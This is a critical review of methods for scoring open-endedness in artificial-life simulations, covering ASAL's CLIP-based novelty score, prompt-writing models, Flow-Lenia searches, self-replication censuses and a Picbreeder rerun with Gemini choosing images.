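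Before ASAL, *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules* (2020) found that the choice of representation affects what a search for variety finds. In its experiments with Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, a single fixed representation biased the discoveries, whether people had designed it or a network had learned it. The paper argues that no one measure of interesting diversity is correct for everybody, because it depends on who is looking and why, and it proposes a system that learns several representations as it explores. ASAL instead uses a single encoder trained on a far wider range of images. This avoids the narrowness of a network trained only on Lenia patterns, but it still applies one idea of similarity to every user.

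### Halfway between two simulations

Similarity between embeddings can also show how smoothly a substrate's behaviour varies with its parameters. Kumar and colleagues took two Boids simulations with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and ran others in between:

$$\theta' = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 .$$

They then measured the CLIP similarity between the final frame of each mixture and that of the original. The mixtures in the middle looked disordered and had the characteristics of neither simulation, rather than changing gradually from one to the other. The team takes this as evidence that the parameter space of Boids is nonlinear and chaotic, and values the similarity curve because it measures something that people could previously only describe.

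The number is useful, but this test may exaggerate how irregular the behaviour is. The parameters in ASAL's Boids are the weights of a neural network, and different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one internal unit responds to neighbours on the left and another to neighbours on the right. Swapping the two units, together with their connections, does not change the behaviour, but averaging the original and swapped weights gives two identical units that respond equally to both sides. The halfway simulation would then be disordered even though the simulations at the two ends behave identically. Repeating the measurement between a simulation and a reordered copy of itself would show how much of the disorder comes from this effect.

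Such curves matter for the search too. The genetic algorithm for illumination relies on small mutations, so it works best if nearby parameters give related behaviours. They may still do so when the result halfway between two distant simulations is poor, because mutations cover only short distances.

### A second model that writes the prompts

Searching without text means giving up control over where the search goes. As a compromise, *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* uses another model to write the prompts as the search proceeds, a method it calls ASAL++. A person supplies the first prompt, and ASAL evolves a Lenia simulation to match it. Gemma 3 then receives a video of the result and proposes the next target. It is instructed to be bold, move away from what came before and use few adjectives. ASAL continues from the best parameters found so far, and the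 loop repeats.

The method has two variants. In Evolved Supervised Targets (EST), the simulation has to match only the newest prompt. In Evolved Temporal Targets (ETT), it has to match every prompt so far, in sequence during the run. The team tried nine starting prompts with each variant, for eight rounds of 2,000 optimisation steps. It then compared the open-endedness score of the final simulation with that of the first, which is an ordinary ASAL result for the starting prompt.

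| Starting prompt | Change with EST | Change with ETT |
|---|---|---|
| a pepperoni pizza | +0.017 | +0.018 |
| a slime mould | −0.002 | +0.002 |
| a flower | +0.012 | +0.004 |
| the garden of eden | +0.001 | −0.002 |
| an extraterrestrial life | +0.027 | 0.000 |
| a monkey | +0.016 | +0.005 |
| a caterpillar | +0.023 | +0.014 |
| a microbe | −0.012 | −0.003 |
| a fungus | +0.004 | −0.020 |
| Mean | +0.009 ± 0.004 | +0.002 ± 0.004 |

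The team concludes that EST increases diversity over plain ASAL, because its mean change is more than twice the stated margin, and that ETT leaves diversity about the same. Recalculating the margins from the nine values shows that they are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the mean. With only nine runs, the 95 per cent interval extends from just below zero to 0.019 for EST and from −0.006 to 0.010 for ETT. The result for EST is therefore borderline, and chance could also explain the difference between the two variants.

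The rise is also small. The average EST simulation scored 0.052, which corresponds to an angle of about 18.5 degrees between a frame and its nearest predecessor. Adding 0.009 would increase the angle to about 20 degrees. It is hard to say whether a viewer would notice the difference.

Even a clear rise would not show that Gemma's ideas had caused it, because the final simulation has had 16,000 optimisation steps and the first only 2,000. Running ASAL for all 16,000 steps on the starting prompt would separate the effect of the new prompts from that of the longer search. Another comparison could draw the prompts at random from a list. If random prompts did equally well, any change of target would be enough to produce the rise, and the second model would be unnecessary.

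The score also misses much of what EST is supposed to do, because it measures novelty within one simulation rather than between rounds. In the run that began with "an extraterrestrial life", the stages varied but did not build on each other. A purple shape that glided across the grid in the first round was gone by the second, and later rounds looked nothing like the early ones. ETT's stages were easier to follow, and one run went from a microbe to clusters of microbes and then to movement, with traces of the earlier prompts still visible.

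ETT's lists tended to get stuck. In the run that began with "a flower", Gemma proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds. Since ETT spreads its prompts evenly over each simulation, four identical prompts at the end of a list of eight reward one that stays the same throughout its second half, which is the opposite of open-ended. The newest prompt also has less influence as the list grows, because by the eighth round it is one of eight targets. The team suggests making Gemma's choices more random, or giving more weight to the term that ties each prompt to its own part of the simulation.

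Gemma also had a strong bias toward biology. After "a pepperoni pizza", it suggested "pulsating bioluminescence", which has nothing to do with pizza. The team suspects that Gemma's training data link pictures like Lenia's with biology and cellular automata. The second model's biases therefore narrow the search in ways that its instructions don't specify.

Simulations also scored lower when their patterns died out, because every frame of an empty grid matches the one before it and adds nothing to the score. Patterns died out less under EST than under ETT, and under EST a new prompt in a later round could bring them back.

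The team also asked Gemma for several alternatives at each round, which turned the single line of prompts into a branching tree. In one tree, which began with "a dying star", another model supplied contrasting conditions for the branches, such as "high energy" and "low energy". The final frames differed considerably after only a few rounds, but every new branch needs its own search. The team presents the trees as illustrations and did not measure their diversity.

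### Local search with occasional expeditions

A later method combines prompts written by a model with a search for variety, and runs in Flow-Lenia, where patterns can't vanish. In Flow-Lenia, matter flows towards places that the rule makes attractive, and each cell passes on exactly as much as it holds (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025, *Flow-Lenia*). With random parameters, ordinary Lenia mostly gives empty grids or patterns that spread without limit, whereas Flow-Lenia mostly gives compact patterns, so a search wastes fewer simulations.

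*Expedition & Expansion* (Khajehabdollahi, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) starts with 1,000 random Flow-Lenia worlds, each described by 235 parameters. Each world runs for 500 steps, and CLIP embeds its final frame. Most of the search consists of small local moves, in which the program picks a world unlike its ten nearest neighbours, mutates it and adds the result to an archive. Every so often, the program launches an expedition. It gives OpenAI's o4-mini 25 unusual pictures from the archive and the list of earlier goals, and o4-mini describes a pattern that might exist but has not yet appeared. The program then takes the world closest to that description and evolves it towards the text for 350 rounds of 16 candidates, which requires 5,600 simulations, compared with one for a local move.

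The expeditions are meant to escape a region that local mutations have exhausted. Across five runs, the combined method found more varied collections than mutation alone, random parameters or a novelty search without expeditions. Worlds found on expeditions also had more descendants in the archive than their number would suggest, so they opened up areas that local mutations then explored. This is better evidence that prompts written by a model help than ASAL++ provides, because the comparison includes the same kind of search without them.

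Khajehabdollahi and colleagues also address a weakness in judging a search by the score it uses. They note that optimisation can exploit CLIP and raise the novelty score of worlds that don't look new to people. They therefore also measured the collections' variety with DINO, which the search had not used, and the advantage held. Agreement between the two encoders makes it less likely that the search merely found a quirk of CLIP, although both encoders could share weaknesses.

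### Novelty without pictures

The most recent alternative replaces the images with the motion inside the simulation. Akhtyrchenko and colleagues describe each particle or cell by how it tends to change over a short window of time. They then measure how much these tendencies differ across the world. If a share $p$ of the particles behaves in one way and the rest in another, and $D$ is the distance between the two behaviours, the heterogeneity is

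$$H = 2p(1-p)\,D .$$

It is zero when every particle behaves alike and largest when the two groups are equal in size. The program records $H$ throughout the run, which gives a curve $h$. It smooths the curve over longer and longer stretches of time $r$ and measures how much it changes from one scale to the next:

$$\text{MSPD}[h] = \int \frac{\lVert \partial h_r / \partial \log r \rVert^2}{\lVert h_r \rVert^2 + \eta^2}\; q(d\log r) .$$

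The name stands for Multi-Scale Path Divergence. The weights $q$ set how much each timescale counts, and the constant $\eta$ keeps a nearly zero curve from scoring high. A world with two groups that always move differently has high heterogeneity but a low score, because its curve is flat. In tests with artificial data, static particles scored zero, random motion scored close to zero, and a blob that split into several moving groups scored highest. The splitting blob resembles the cell division that a prompt applied to a single frame can't confirm.

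MSPD and ASAL's score both give a frozen world zero, but they differ on the other simple worlds described earlier. A slow change of colour adds nothing to MSPD when the program measures only how particles move. A repeating cycle can score well for as long as it runs if the heterogeneity rises and falls with it, because MSPD does not depend on whether the world has been in the same state before. It measures how a world's activity is organised over time, which may accompany novelty but is distinct from it.

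Akhtyrchenko and colleagues applied MSPD to the same 262,144 Life-like rules, and evolved settings for Flow-Lenia and Particle Life++ to raise the score. The evolved settings beat comparable random ones in nine of ten groups for Flow-Lenia and all seven for Particle Life++. For the cellular automata, they compared the top rule in the full ranking with random rules, so it was almost certain to score higher. These results show that a search can raise the score, but they include no human ratings. The team's preliminary attempts to compare MSPD directly with ASAL on a shared task were inconclusive.

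## Does novelty in embedding space track life or human interest?

Akhtyrchenko and colleagues showed that a search can raise their score, but they did not ask whether people find the winning worlds more interesting. ASAL's open-endedness score has the same gap, and Kumar and colleagues bridge it with an argument instead of an experiment:

- Open-endedness is subjective, so a measure of it needs an observer.
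- Novelty captures open-endedness in a general way, provided that it is novelty in the right representation. The representation takes the observer's place.
- Foundation models, meaning large networks trained on broad data, such as CLIP and DINOv2, represent images much as people do.
- A simulation that keeps producing novelty in a model's embedding space will therefore keep producing novelty for a person who watches it.

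*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why the observer matters with an imagined system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find the designs new but could learn nothing from them. An engineering student would find them new and could learn from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new. Many researchers nevertheless define open-ended evolution without an observer. According to *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024), they largely agree on its hallmarks, chiefly a continuing supply of new adaptations and a continuing growth of complexity. An adaptation helps an organism survive no matter who is watching, but someone still has to decide which adaptations count as new, so measuring open-endedness still depends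 on an observer.

The link between open-endedness and novelty in the right representation depends heavily on what "right" means. Kumar and colleagues accept that new things are not always interesting, so a representation is presumably right only if it ignores uninteresting differences. That condition makes the claim close to a definition and hard to refute. It is still an open question whether CLIP's representation meets the condition.

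### Do encoders see likeness as people do?

Kumar and colleagues cite studies of perceptual similarity by Richard Zhang and colleagues (2018) and Stephanie Fu and colleagues (2023). Such studies typically compare a network's distances with people's judgements of which pictures look alike. Phillip Isola worked on both studies and on ASAL, so results from other teams are a useful check. When Croce and colleagues ran the NIGHTS test, ordinary CLIP matched people's judgements about 87 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This is good evidence that CLIP's measure of similarity resembles ours for ordinary pictures. It is weaker evidence for pictures that a search has selected, because an attacker's small changes could destroy that agreement. A search over simulation rules can't adjust single pixels, but it does favour worlds whose changes CLIP exaggerates.

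These tests also check only the order of the differences, whereas the open-endedness score averages their sizes. Take two invented worlds with two changes each, and measure the changes on two scales, one of which is the square root of the other:

| World | First change | Second change | Average | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| One jump, then nothing | 0.09 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.15 |

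Both scales order any two changes the same way, so they would do equally well on NIGHTS. But the world with one jump scores higher on the first scale, and the steady world scores higher on the second. An encoder could therefore match human judgments on every NIGHTS comparison and still rank worlds differently than people do.

Kumar and colleagues also appeal to the platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues, again including Isola, proposed in 2024. It holds that different foundation models are converging on the same representation, which reflects the statistics of the real world. If so, the choice of encoder should matter little. Some evidence supports this. ASAL produced similar-looking collections with CLIP and DINOv2, and in Khajehabdollahi and colleagues' search of Flow-Lenia, the advantage measured with CLIP held when they measured it with DINO. But Croce and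 colleagues made pictures that matched photographs almost perfectly when measured with CLIP and hardly at all when measured with DINO.

Even if models converged completely with one another, their representations might not match people's, because encoders trained on similar web photographs could share biases that people lack. The convergence hypothesis also concerns the statistics of the real world, and most cellular automata look nothing like the real world.

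### An observer that learns

Kumar and colleagues cite Hughes and colleagues in support of measuring open-endedness by novelty in a representation. The definition that Hughes and colleagues give is more demanding. Their observer watches a system produce a sequence of artifacts (pictures, designs or anything else), and tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

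$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists\, T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that whenever the observer stops studying, some later artifact will be harder to predict. Learnability means that studying for longer always makes any given artifact easier to predict. A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned what the noise is like finds later noise no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the observer may keep seeing something new, but the system is not learnable because earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

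ASAL's score has no such safeguard. A slide show of unrelated photographs would probably score far higher than the 0.052 that the ASAL++ simulations averaged, because each slide differs greatly from those before it. But once an observer has learned what kinds of pictures the slide show contains, the later slides are no harder to predict than the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues point out that novelty, as they define it, need not be related to distances between artifacts.

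A frozen encoder can replace only part of the observer. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix its measure of error in advance, without knowledge of the system, because it could otherwise choose a measure that made any system look open-ended. This measure also determines which features are worth predicting, so it takes the place of "interestingness" in their definition. CLIP's frozen embeddings can fill this role. But the observer's predictions must change with experience, and CLIP's weights stay the same however many frames it embeds.

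ASAL does keep the earlier frames, however, and this amounts to a very simple kind of learning. Imagine an observer who expects every future frame to look like one already seen. With $u_T$ as the embedding of frame $T$, the error is

$$\ell(t,T) = 1 - \max_{s\le t}\,\langle u_T, u_s\rangle .$$

A longer memory can lower this error but never raise it. ASAL's 32 frames give 496 values of $\ell(t,T)$, one for each pair with $t<T$, and the score averages the 31 in which the observer predicts the next frame. A program could compute the other 465 from the embeddings it already has, which would show whether frames further ahead are harder to predict and how much a longer memory helps.

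An observer that relies only on memory can still find novelty in a simple, predictable change. Suppose a world's colour drifts by 10 degrees per frame in embedding space. Frames further ahead lie further from everything in memory, and each extra frame brings the memory closer to them. The drift therefore meets both of Hughes and colleagues' conditions for 18 frames, until the colour is opposite its starting point. An observer that can extrapolate would be able to predict the rest after a few frames, so it would find no novelty in the same world. A person would probably get bored with it quickly too.

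Hughes and colleagues also allow for a system that is open-ended only up to some time horizon. Life-like cellular automata on ASAL's grid can be open-ended at most in this sense. The grid has 64 by 64 cells, which gives $2^{4096}$ possible states, and because the rules involve no chance, every run must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat from there. The number of states is far too large to force a repeat within a run of 2,048 steps, but because it is finite, no score for such a run can show that novelty would continue forever.

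### Can a fixed measure keep up?

Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham object to scoring open-endedness at all. They argue that every measure is based on a model of the system, which lists the kinds of things in it and what they can do. An open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, and from then on the measure misses the behaviour that makes the system open-ended.

In *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, Stepney (2025) distinguishes three levels of novelty. Variation gives new instances of known types, innovation adds a type or behaviour that the model lacked, and transformation requires a new concept. In a world of gliding creatures, a faster glider would be a variation, and a creature that builds gliders would be an innovation. The first appearance of heredity would be a transformation, because an observer would need the concept of inheritance to describe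 it. A system counts as open-ended only if it keeps producing innovations and transformations, because variation explores a space that already existed.

By this standard, a simulation is not open-ended if its fixed code determines everything that can happen in it, which seems to rule out all 262,144 Life-like rules. One could reply that the verdict depends on the level of description, because a new kind of moving pattern can appear even though no state of the grid counts as new. Stepney's own remedy is code that can modify itself. Channon and colleagues describe an example, Genelife, which extends the Game of Life by giving every live cell a genome that sets the cell's update rule.

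Stepney and Hickinbotham demonstrated their approach on Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which the molecules are short programs that copy one another. Parasites appear, and the other molecules evolve defences. According to Channon and colleagues, the pair began with general measures of evolutionary activity, then designed new ones for the particular innovations that appeared. They concluded that any study of open-endedness will have to do the same.

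The geometry of the open-endedness score makes their objection precise. An embedding is a direction, and only a finite number of directions can all lie at least 10 degrees apart. If a program kept sampling frames forever, it would eventually run out of frames more than 10 degrees from every earlier one. The same is true of any smaller angle, so the average score of every world must fall towards zero. In 512 dimensions, 32 frames come nowhere near the limit, but no world could keep a high score forever, as open-endedness would require.

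Hughes and colleagues disagree with Stepney and Hickinbotham and consider measurement possible and important. They argue that open-endedness becomes a claim experiments can test once a researcher specifies the observer. Both positions still require something to change as the system does. Stepney and Hickinbotham have the researcher revise the measure, while Hughes and colleagues keep the measure of error fixed and have the observer revise its predictions. The two groups differ over whether anyone can decide in advance which features will matter. *TerraLingua* (2026), which presents a simulated society of agents driven by language models, agrees with Stepney and Hickinbotham. It objects that earlier systems define in advance what counts as interesting, and its own analysis of the agents' behaviour takes place afterwards and does not influence them.

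Kumar and colleagues could answer that CLIP was trained on a vast range of subjects and is not a model of any one simulation, so a world may surprise its designer while staying within what CLIP can tell apart. That is a fair defence of the score as a first general measure, of the kind that Stepney and Hickinbotham themselves begin with. It also fits *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), which acknowledges that the definition of open-endedness is disputed and offers its search as a practical step. The objection is much more serious for anyone who reads a high score as proof that a world is open-ended.

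### A census of self-replication

A score can also fail to track self-replication, a more concrete sign of life. Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, searched the same 262,144 Life-like rules for patterns that multiply and compared the results with ASAL's scores. Kumar and colleagues mention self-replication first among the things that researchers find hard to design into a simulation, so a link between replication and the open-endedness score would have been welcome, though they never claimed that the score measures it.

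The census had three stages. In the first, a program ran each rule on a 64 by 64 grid from two random starts, with 15 and 35 per cent of the cells on. Each run lasted 256 steps, and the program took a snapshot every 64. It flagged a rule if the number of separate clusters of live cells kept rising from snapshot to snapshot, or if it found at least three instances of the same cluster, including rotated and mirrored copies. It flagged 20,152 rules, or 7.69 per cent.

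In the second stage, Yin ran 1,000 of the flagged rules for 512 steps with eight snapshots, and 978 passed again. The third stage tested for cause and effect. The program took a multiplying pattern from each of the 978, placed it alone on an empty grid and checked that it still multiplied. Then, in each of ten trials, it deleted one cell from the pattern and ran the rule again. The rule passed if the deletion stopped the copying in at least half of the trials. In HighLife, a well-known relative of the Game of Life, a single starting cluster became eight, but with one cell missing it did not multiply.

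| Result of the third stage | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a cell usually stopped the copying | 203 | 20.8% |
| The pattern multiplied alone and usually survived the deletion | 571 | 58.4% |
| Patterns multiplied in a random start but not alone | 119 | 12.2% |
| The program could not test the rule | 85 | 8.7% |

Multiplying the three pass rates gives Yin's estimate that 1.56 per cent of all rules, or roughly 4,100, support causal self-replication. This standard is strict because it excludes patterns that copy themselves even when damaged, which are arguably the better replicators. Including them would raise the estimate to about 6 per cent.

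The first stage is much looser. A cluster count can rise because a large cluster breaks up, and several identical blocks can form from a random start without any of them copying another. Yin's test counts the Game of Life as positive, although random starts there mostly leave small patterns that sit still or blink. The result also depends strongly on run length. When Yin tested 2,500 unflagged rules for 512 steps at the original settings, 66 per cent passed. If those rules were typical, the longer test would have flagged about 69 per cent of all rules instead of 7.69 per cent. This also makes the second stage less reassuring, since most of the unflagged rules would have passed it too.

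Yin then compared ASAL's scores with the first-stage labels and found a rank correlation of −0.002. With so many rules, the sampling error is also about 0.002, so the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. Because the label has only two values, the correlation could not have exceeded 0.46 even if every flagged rule had outscored every other rule. In a randomly chosen pair of one flagged and one unflagged rule, the flagged rule has the higher score 49.8 per cent of the time.

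False positives among the flagged rules would not have hidden a strong link between ASAL's scores and replication. Suppose that the fifth of flagged rules that showed causal replication outscored unflagged rules 75 per cent of the time, and that the rest did so half the time. The correlation would then be about 0.047, more than 20 times the sampling error. Replicators among the unflagged rules are a bigger worry, because if they are nearly as common there as among the flagged rules, the comparison would be weak evidence about replication. The labels also describe only the first 256 steps of a run, whereas ASAL's scores cover 2,048. Yin does not report a correlation for the 203 rules that passed the deletion test, whose labels are the most trustworthy.

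Yin concludes that replication is independent of visual open-endedness, but a correlation of zero doesn't establish that. It rules out only a steady rise or fall across the whole ranking. The correlation would also be zero if replicating rules clustered in the middle, or were common at both the top and the bottom. Someone using ASAL looks only at the top of the list, and the correlation doesn't show how many of those rules replicate.

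There is good reason not to expect a positive link, because a successful replicator fills the grid with copies of itself, which makes the grid look much the same from one frame to the next. Yin notes that many replicating rules produce repetitive pictures. Simple properties did distinguish the flagged rules. In a sample of 300 flagged and 300 unflagged rules, the number of live cells changed by an average of 21 per cent of the grid per step under the flagged rules and 34.5 per cent under the others. A statistical model based on this and four other measures ranked a flagged rule above an unflagged one 85 per cent of the time. Comparing this with ASAL's 49.8 per cent is not quite fair, because Yin fitted the model to these labels, but the result does show that the simulations contain information about the labels that the open-endedness score doesn't capture.

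### What the frames leave out

The frames themselves lack some of that information. If ASAL's 32 frames are evenly spaced, they are 64 steps apart, so a program can't use them to measure how the number of live cells changes from one step to the next. It can't follow movement either. A glider, a moving pattern in the Game of Life, travels one cell diagonally every four steps, or 16 cells between frames. Two frames with a glider in different places look the same whether one glider moved or the first died and another formed.

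More frames, or a model that processes video, would capture the motion but still not establish causes. The 119 rules whose patterns multiplied only among other patterns could look just like the others in a video of a run from a random start. Yin's program could tell them apart because it isolated a pattern and ran the rule again, which a score computed from recordings can't do, however good the encoder is.

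Many simulations also contain state that the image doesn't show. If a renderer draws all of Genelife's live cells in white, evolution could replace every genome on the grid without immediately changing the image. In Boids, each object has a velocity as well as a position. Unless the renderer also draws headings, the same arrangement of dots could be a flock travelling together or one about to scatter. In Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?*, the biochemist Stuart Kauffman describes how evolution finds new uses for old parts. Feathers that kept animals warm later served for flight and courtship. The new use may be a major innovation even if the feather looks the same.

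The renderer can add novelty as well as hide it. In Particle Life, colours only label the six types of particle, so six colours can be assigned in 720 ways without changing the dynamics. A measure of the dynamics should give all 720 versions the same score, but CLIP is sensitive to colour and may score them differently. A renderer that coloured cells by their age would make even a frozen world appear to change. Rendering the same runs with several palettes would show how much the scores depend on the choice of colours, but Kumar and colleagues report no such test.

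These omissions matter because definitions of life mostly concern processes. Stepney proposes that a living thing must continually produce and maintain itself, act towards its own goals, and adapt without a fixed end point. No virtual system yet meets all three requirements. A frame may show a round body with a clear edge, but it doesn't show whether the body is rebuilding that edge or the rule would produce it anyway.

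### Forms with no photographs

The argument for searching without a prompt was that some forms of artificial life may not have names yet, but CLIP may be least reliable on those forms. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, which directly pushed it to separate a jellyfish from a pizza. Training gave it much less pressure to separate two shapes that nobody has photographed or described. CLIP might place both near "abstract pattern" and miss a difference that a person would notice at once. It might also place them far apart just because one has the texture of a carpet.

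Kumar and colleagues doubt that training an encoder on the simulation's own images would help. They argue that images from a single substrate are not very varied, so the encoder may not learn the distinctions that people make. The broader training of CLIP and DINOv2 did seem to help in Lenia and Boids, but both substrates readily produce images that resemble familiar things, such as cells, bacteria or flocks of birds.

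That resemblance is another problem for a field that wants to study life as it could be. The philosopher Carol Cleland argues in Scientific American that attempts to build new life rely too heavily on the one example we know, and that nobody can tell which features of life on Earth are essential. Cleland was not discussing ASAL, but her point applies to an encoder that learned what living things look like from photographs taken on Earth. A search for a varied collection may keep worlds that look like different microbes, because CLIP can tell microbes apart, but discard truly alien ones as near-duplicates.

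A version of NIGHTS made from simulation frames would test this directly. Researchers would show people a frame from one world, ask which of two others is more like it, and compare their answers with CLIP's. If agreement stayed near 87 per cent, the argument from human-like representations would be much stronger. If it fell close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, the ranking of worlds would have little to do with the similarities people see.

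### Asking people

Kumar and colleagues describe their measurements as "human-aligned", but they report no study with human raters. The simplest study would show people pairs of runs, one high-scoring and one low-scoring, and ask which keeps showing them something new. With 200 independent judgements, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues suggest another approach, measuring how well people can predict a system. A participant could watch part of a run and then pick the real later frame from several decoys. If the real frames were hard to pick at first but became easier as the participant watched more, the system would be both new and learnable for that person.

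Other researchers avoid needing a general model of human interest by letting one person steer the search. Morel and colleagues' 2025 system begins with 250 random simulations and describes each final picture with ten general features, such as its average brightness. It then picks a random target within the range of features found so far, takes the earlier simulation closest to that target, changes its parameters slightly and runs it again. Choosing targets at random gradually makes the collection more varied. The user adds a condition that the picture should meet. In half of the rounds, chosen at random, the program starts only from simulations that meet this condition. If the user changes the condition, the program relabels the simulations it has already run and continues.

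Morel and colleagues tested this on Lenia and on Gray-Scott, a simulation of two reacting chemicals that form patterns. The condition was that the pattern fill 60 to 70 per cent of the picture.

| Method | Gray-Scott: pictures that met the condition | Seconds per such picture | Lenia: pictures that met the condition | Seconds per such picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.68% | 22.8 | 8.33% | 9.2 |
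| Search for variety alone | 5.60% | 6.9 | 10.99% | 7.5 |
| Search for variety with the condition | 13.66% | 3.0 | 19.46% | 4.3 |

The guided search also found more variety than the unguided search among the pictures that met the condition, and almost as much variety overall. A suitable picture every three or four seconds is fast enough for a person to react and redirect the search, whereas one of ASAL's prompt searches runs 160,000 simulations before it ends.

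However, the experiment had no participants. The researchers set the condition in advance and never changed it, so the results show that the program can follow an instruction, not that people found what they were looking for. The measure of variety was again fixed, based on 13 standard texture features, and Morel and colleagues accept that any such choice biases what a search finds. They also acknowledge that people can't always express their interests as measurable conditions. A user can easily ask for a pattern that fills two-thirds of the picture, but specifying one that seems alive is much harder. For such cases, they suggest letting users mark examples as wanted or unwanted.

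## Does a model that looks and chooses do better than a similarity score?

Users of Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, bred thousands of pictures by selecting the ones they preferred, without ever having to describe what they were looking for. In 2026 a team repeated the experiment with a generative vision-language model choosing in their place. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* assumes that foundation models can represent what people find interesting, and the new experiment casts some doubt on that assumption.

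### Breeding pictures without a target

Picbreeder drew its images with CPPNs, small networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into a colour. A user selected one or more of 15 images and received 15 new ones made by mutating and crossing the selected networks. Users could publish results they liked, and anyone else could then branch them, starting a separate line of evolution from a copy. Mutations could add units and connections, so the networks grew as images passed from one person to the next.

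Branching let users evolve images for more generations than one person could before tiring. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that the average published image had taken about 20 generations in the session that produced it, but 151 counting its ancestors. By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 images, including faces, animals and landscapes, and 88 per cent of them were branches of earlier ones. A few enthusiasts did much of the work, and one user published over 2,500 images. An image's total number of generations had little correlation with its average rating (0.088).

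Researchers treat Picbreeder as the standard case of open-ended search by human taste because the site as a whole had no goal, yet it kept producing recognisable new things. A user might set out to breed a fish, but could drop the plan when something better turned up. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who mutates an egg, gets a teapot and carries on from there. Their dataset contains 9,758 published images and the ancestry of each, so others can study how they evolved.

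In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used six Picbreeder images as targets. They ran the site's own algorithm with a fitness function that rewarded likeness to one of the six. Each run lasted up to 30,000 generations of 150 images, or 4.5 million candidates. For the three most difficult images, which included a skull and a butterfly, all 20 runs failed. Picbreeder's users had reached the skull in 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 candidates.

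The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People kept them because they were appealing in their own right, but a fitness function that measures likeness to a skull would discard them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of likeness would make this worse, because it would penalise these stepping stones more reliably. The same concern applies to a CLIP score for the prompt "a skull", although that target is easier because any skull would score well, not just one exact picture.

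The comparison is uneven in one respect, since nobody on Picbreeder was trying to find that particular skull. It stands out only because thousands of other published images did not turn into skulls. Finding any good image is easier than finding one chosen in advance. Woolley and Stanley accept that the skull appeared only once, but reply that Picbreeder's real achievement was to keep producing interesting images. An automatic replacement for Picbreeder's users would need to do the same.

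### Gemini in the users' place

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro making the choices (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). At the start of each session, the model sees 100 images from the archive, 20 from each of five groups: top-rated, best new, most branched, latest and random. It either branches from one of them or starts from new random networks. It then selects parents from 15 images in each generation and, at the twentieth, publishes one image with a title. Separate instances of the model rate published images from 1 to 5. Ten agents work in parallel on a shared archive, and a run of 2,000 sessions produces 2,000 images. The team ran each experiment with six random seeds.

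The sessions have a fixed length because Gemini, when free to stop, published an image almost at once and then published minor variations of it. Human sessions varied far more in length, with half lasting 11 generations or fewer and one lasting 765.

Unlike Picbreeder's users, the agents were also given a goal. The paper describes them as having no explicit objective, but their prompt states that their goal is "to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects". This leaves the choice of object open, but Picbreeder's users were also free to evolve abstract patterns such as stripes.

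### Four ways to measure an archive

The team found the human archive more evocative and more varied than Gemini's, and looked for measures that would capture the difference. The first, semantic recall, asks how well the archive covers a list of 1,824 nouns for things that can be pictured. A dual encoder, SigLIP 2, embeds the nouns and the images. For each noun, the program finds the most similar image, and the score is in effect the average of these best similarities:

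$$R = \frac{1}{1824}\sum_{w}\max_i\,\cos(v_w, u_i),$$

where $v_w$ is the embedding of noun $w$ and $u_i$ that of image $i$. An archive with one good fish, one good teapot and one good skull does better than an archive with three good fish.

Visual coverage measures how far the images spread out. It uses a version of SigLIP 2 that its developers adjusted to match human perception more closely. The program starts with a random image, then repeatedly adds the image that lies furthest from all those already chosen, until it has a set $C$ of 100 representatives. The score is the smallest radius at which spheres around the representatives contain the whole archive:

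$$r = \max_i\,\min_{c\in C}\,d(u_i, c).$$

Semantic coverage is the same calculation on text. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each image, and a text encoder embeds the captions.

Both coverage scores depend mostly on the most unusual images. Suppose an archive has 101 images, each equally far from all the others. Adding 1,899 copies of one of them would leave the radius unchanged, even though a visitor would then see little but that image. Copies lower the score only if they replace images that would have been different.

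The fourth measure, tree balance, is high when descendants are spread evenly across the branches of the family tree and low when most images descend from a few ancestors. A higher value is not always better, since choosing at random gives a very even tree.

### Recognisable but repetitive

The default agent sees the current and previous steps, has no assigned personality, and makes no random choices. In the random baseline, a program makes every selection, branching and publication decision at random.

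| Who chose | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Gemini, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Gemini, 25% random choices | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
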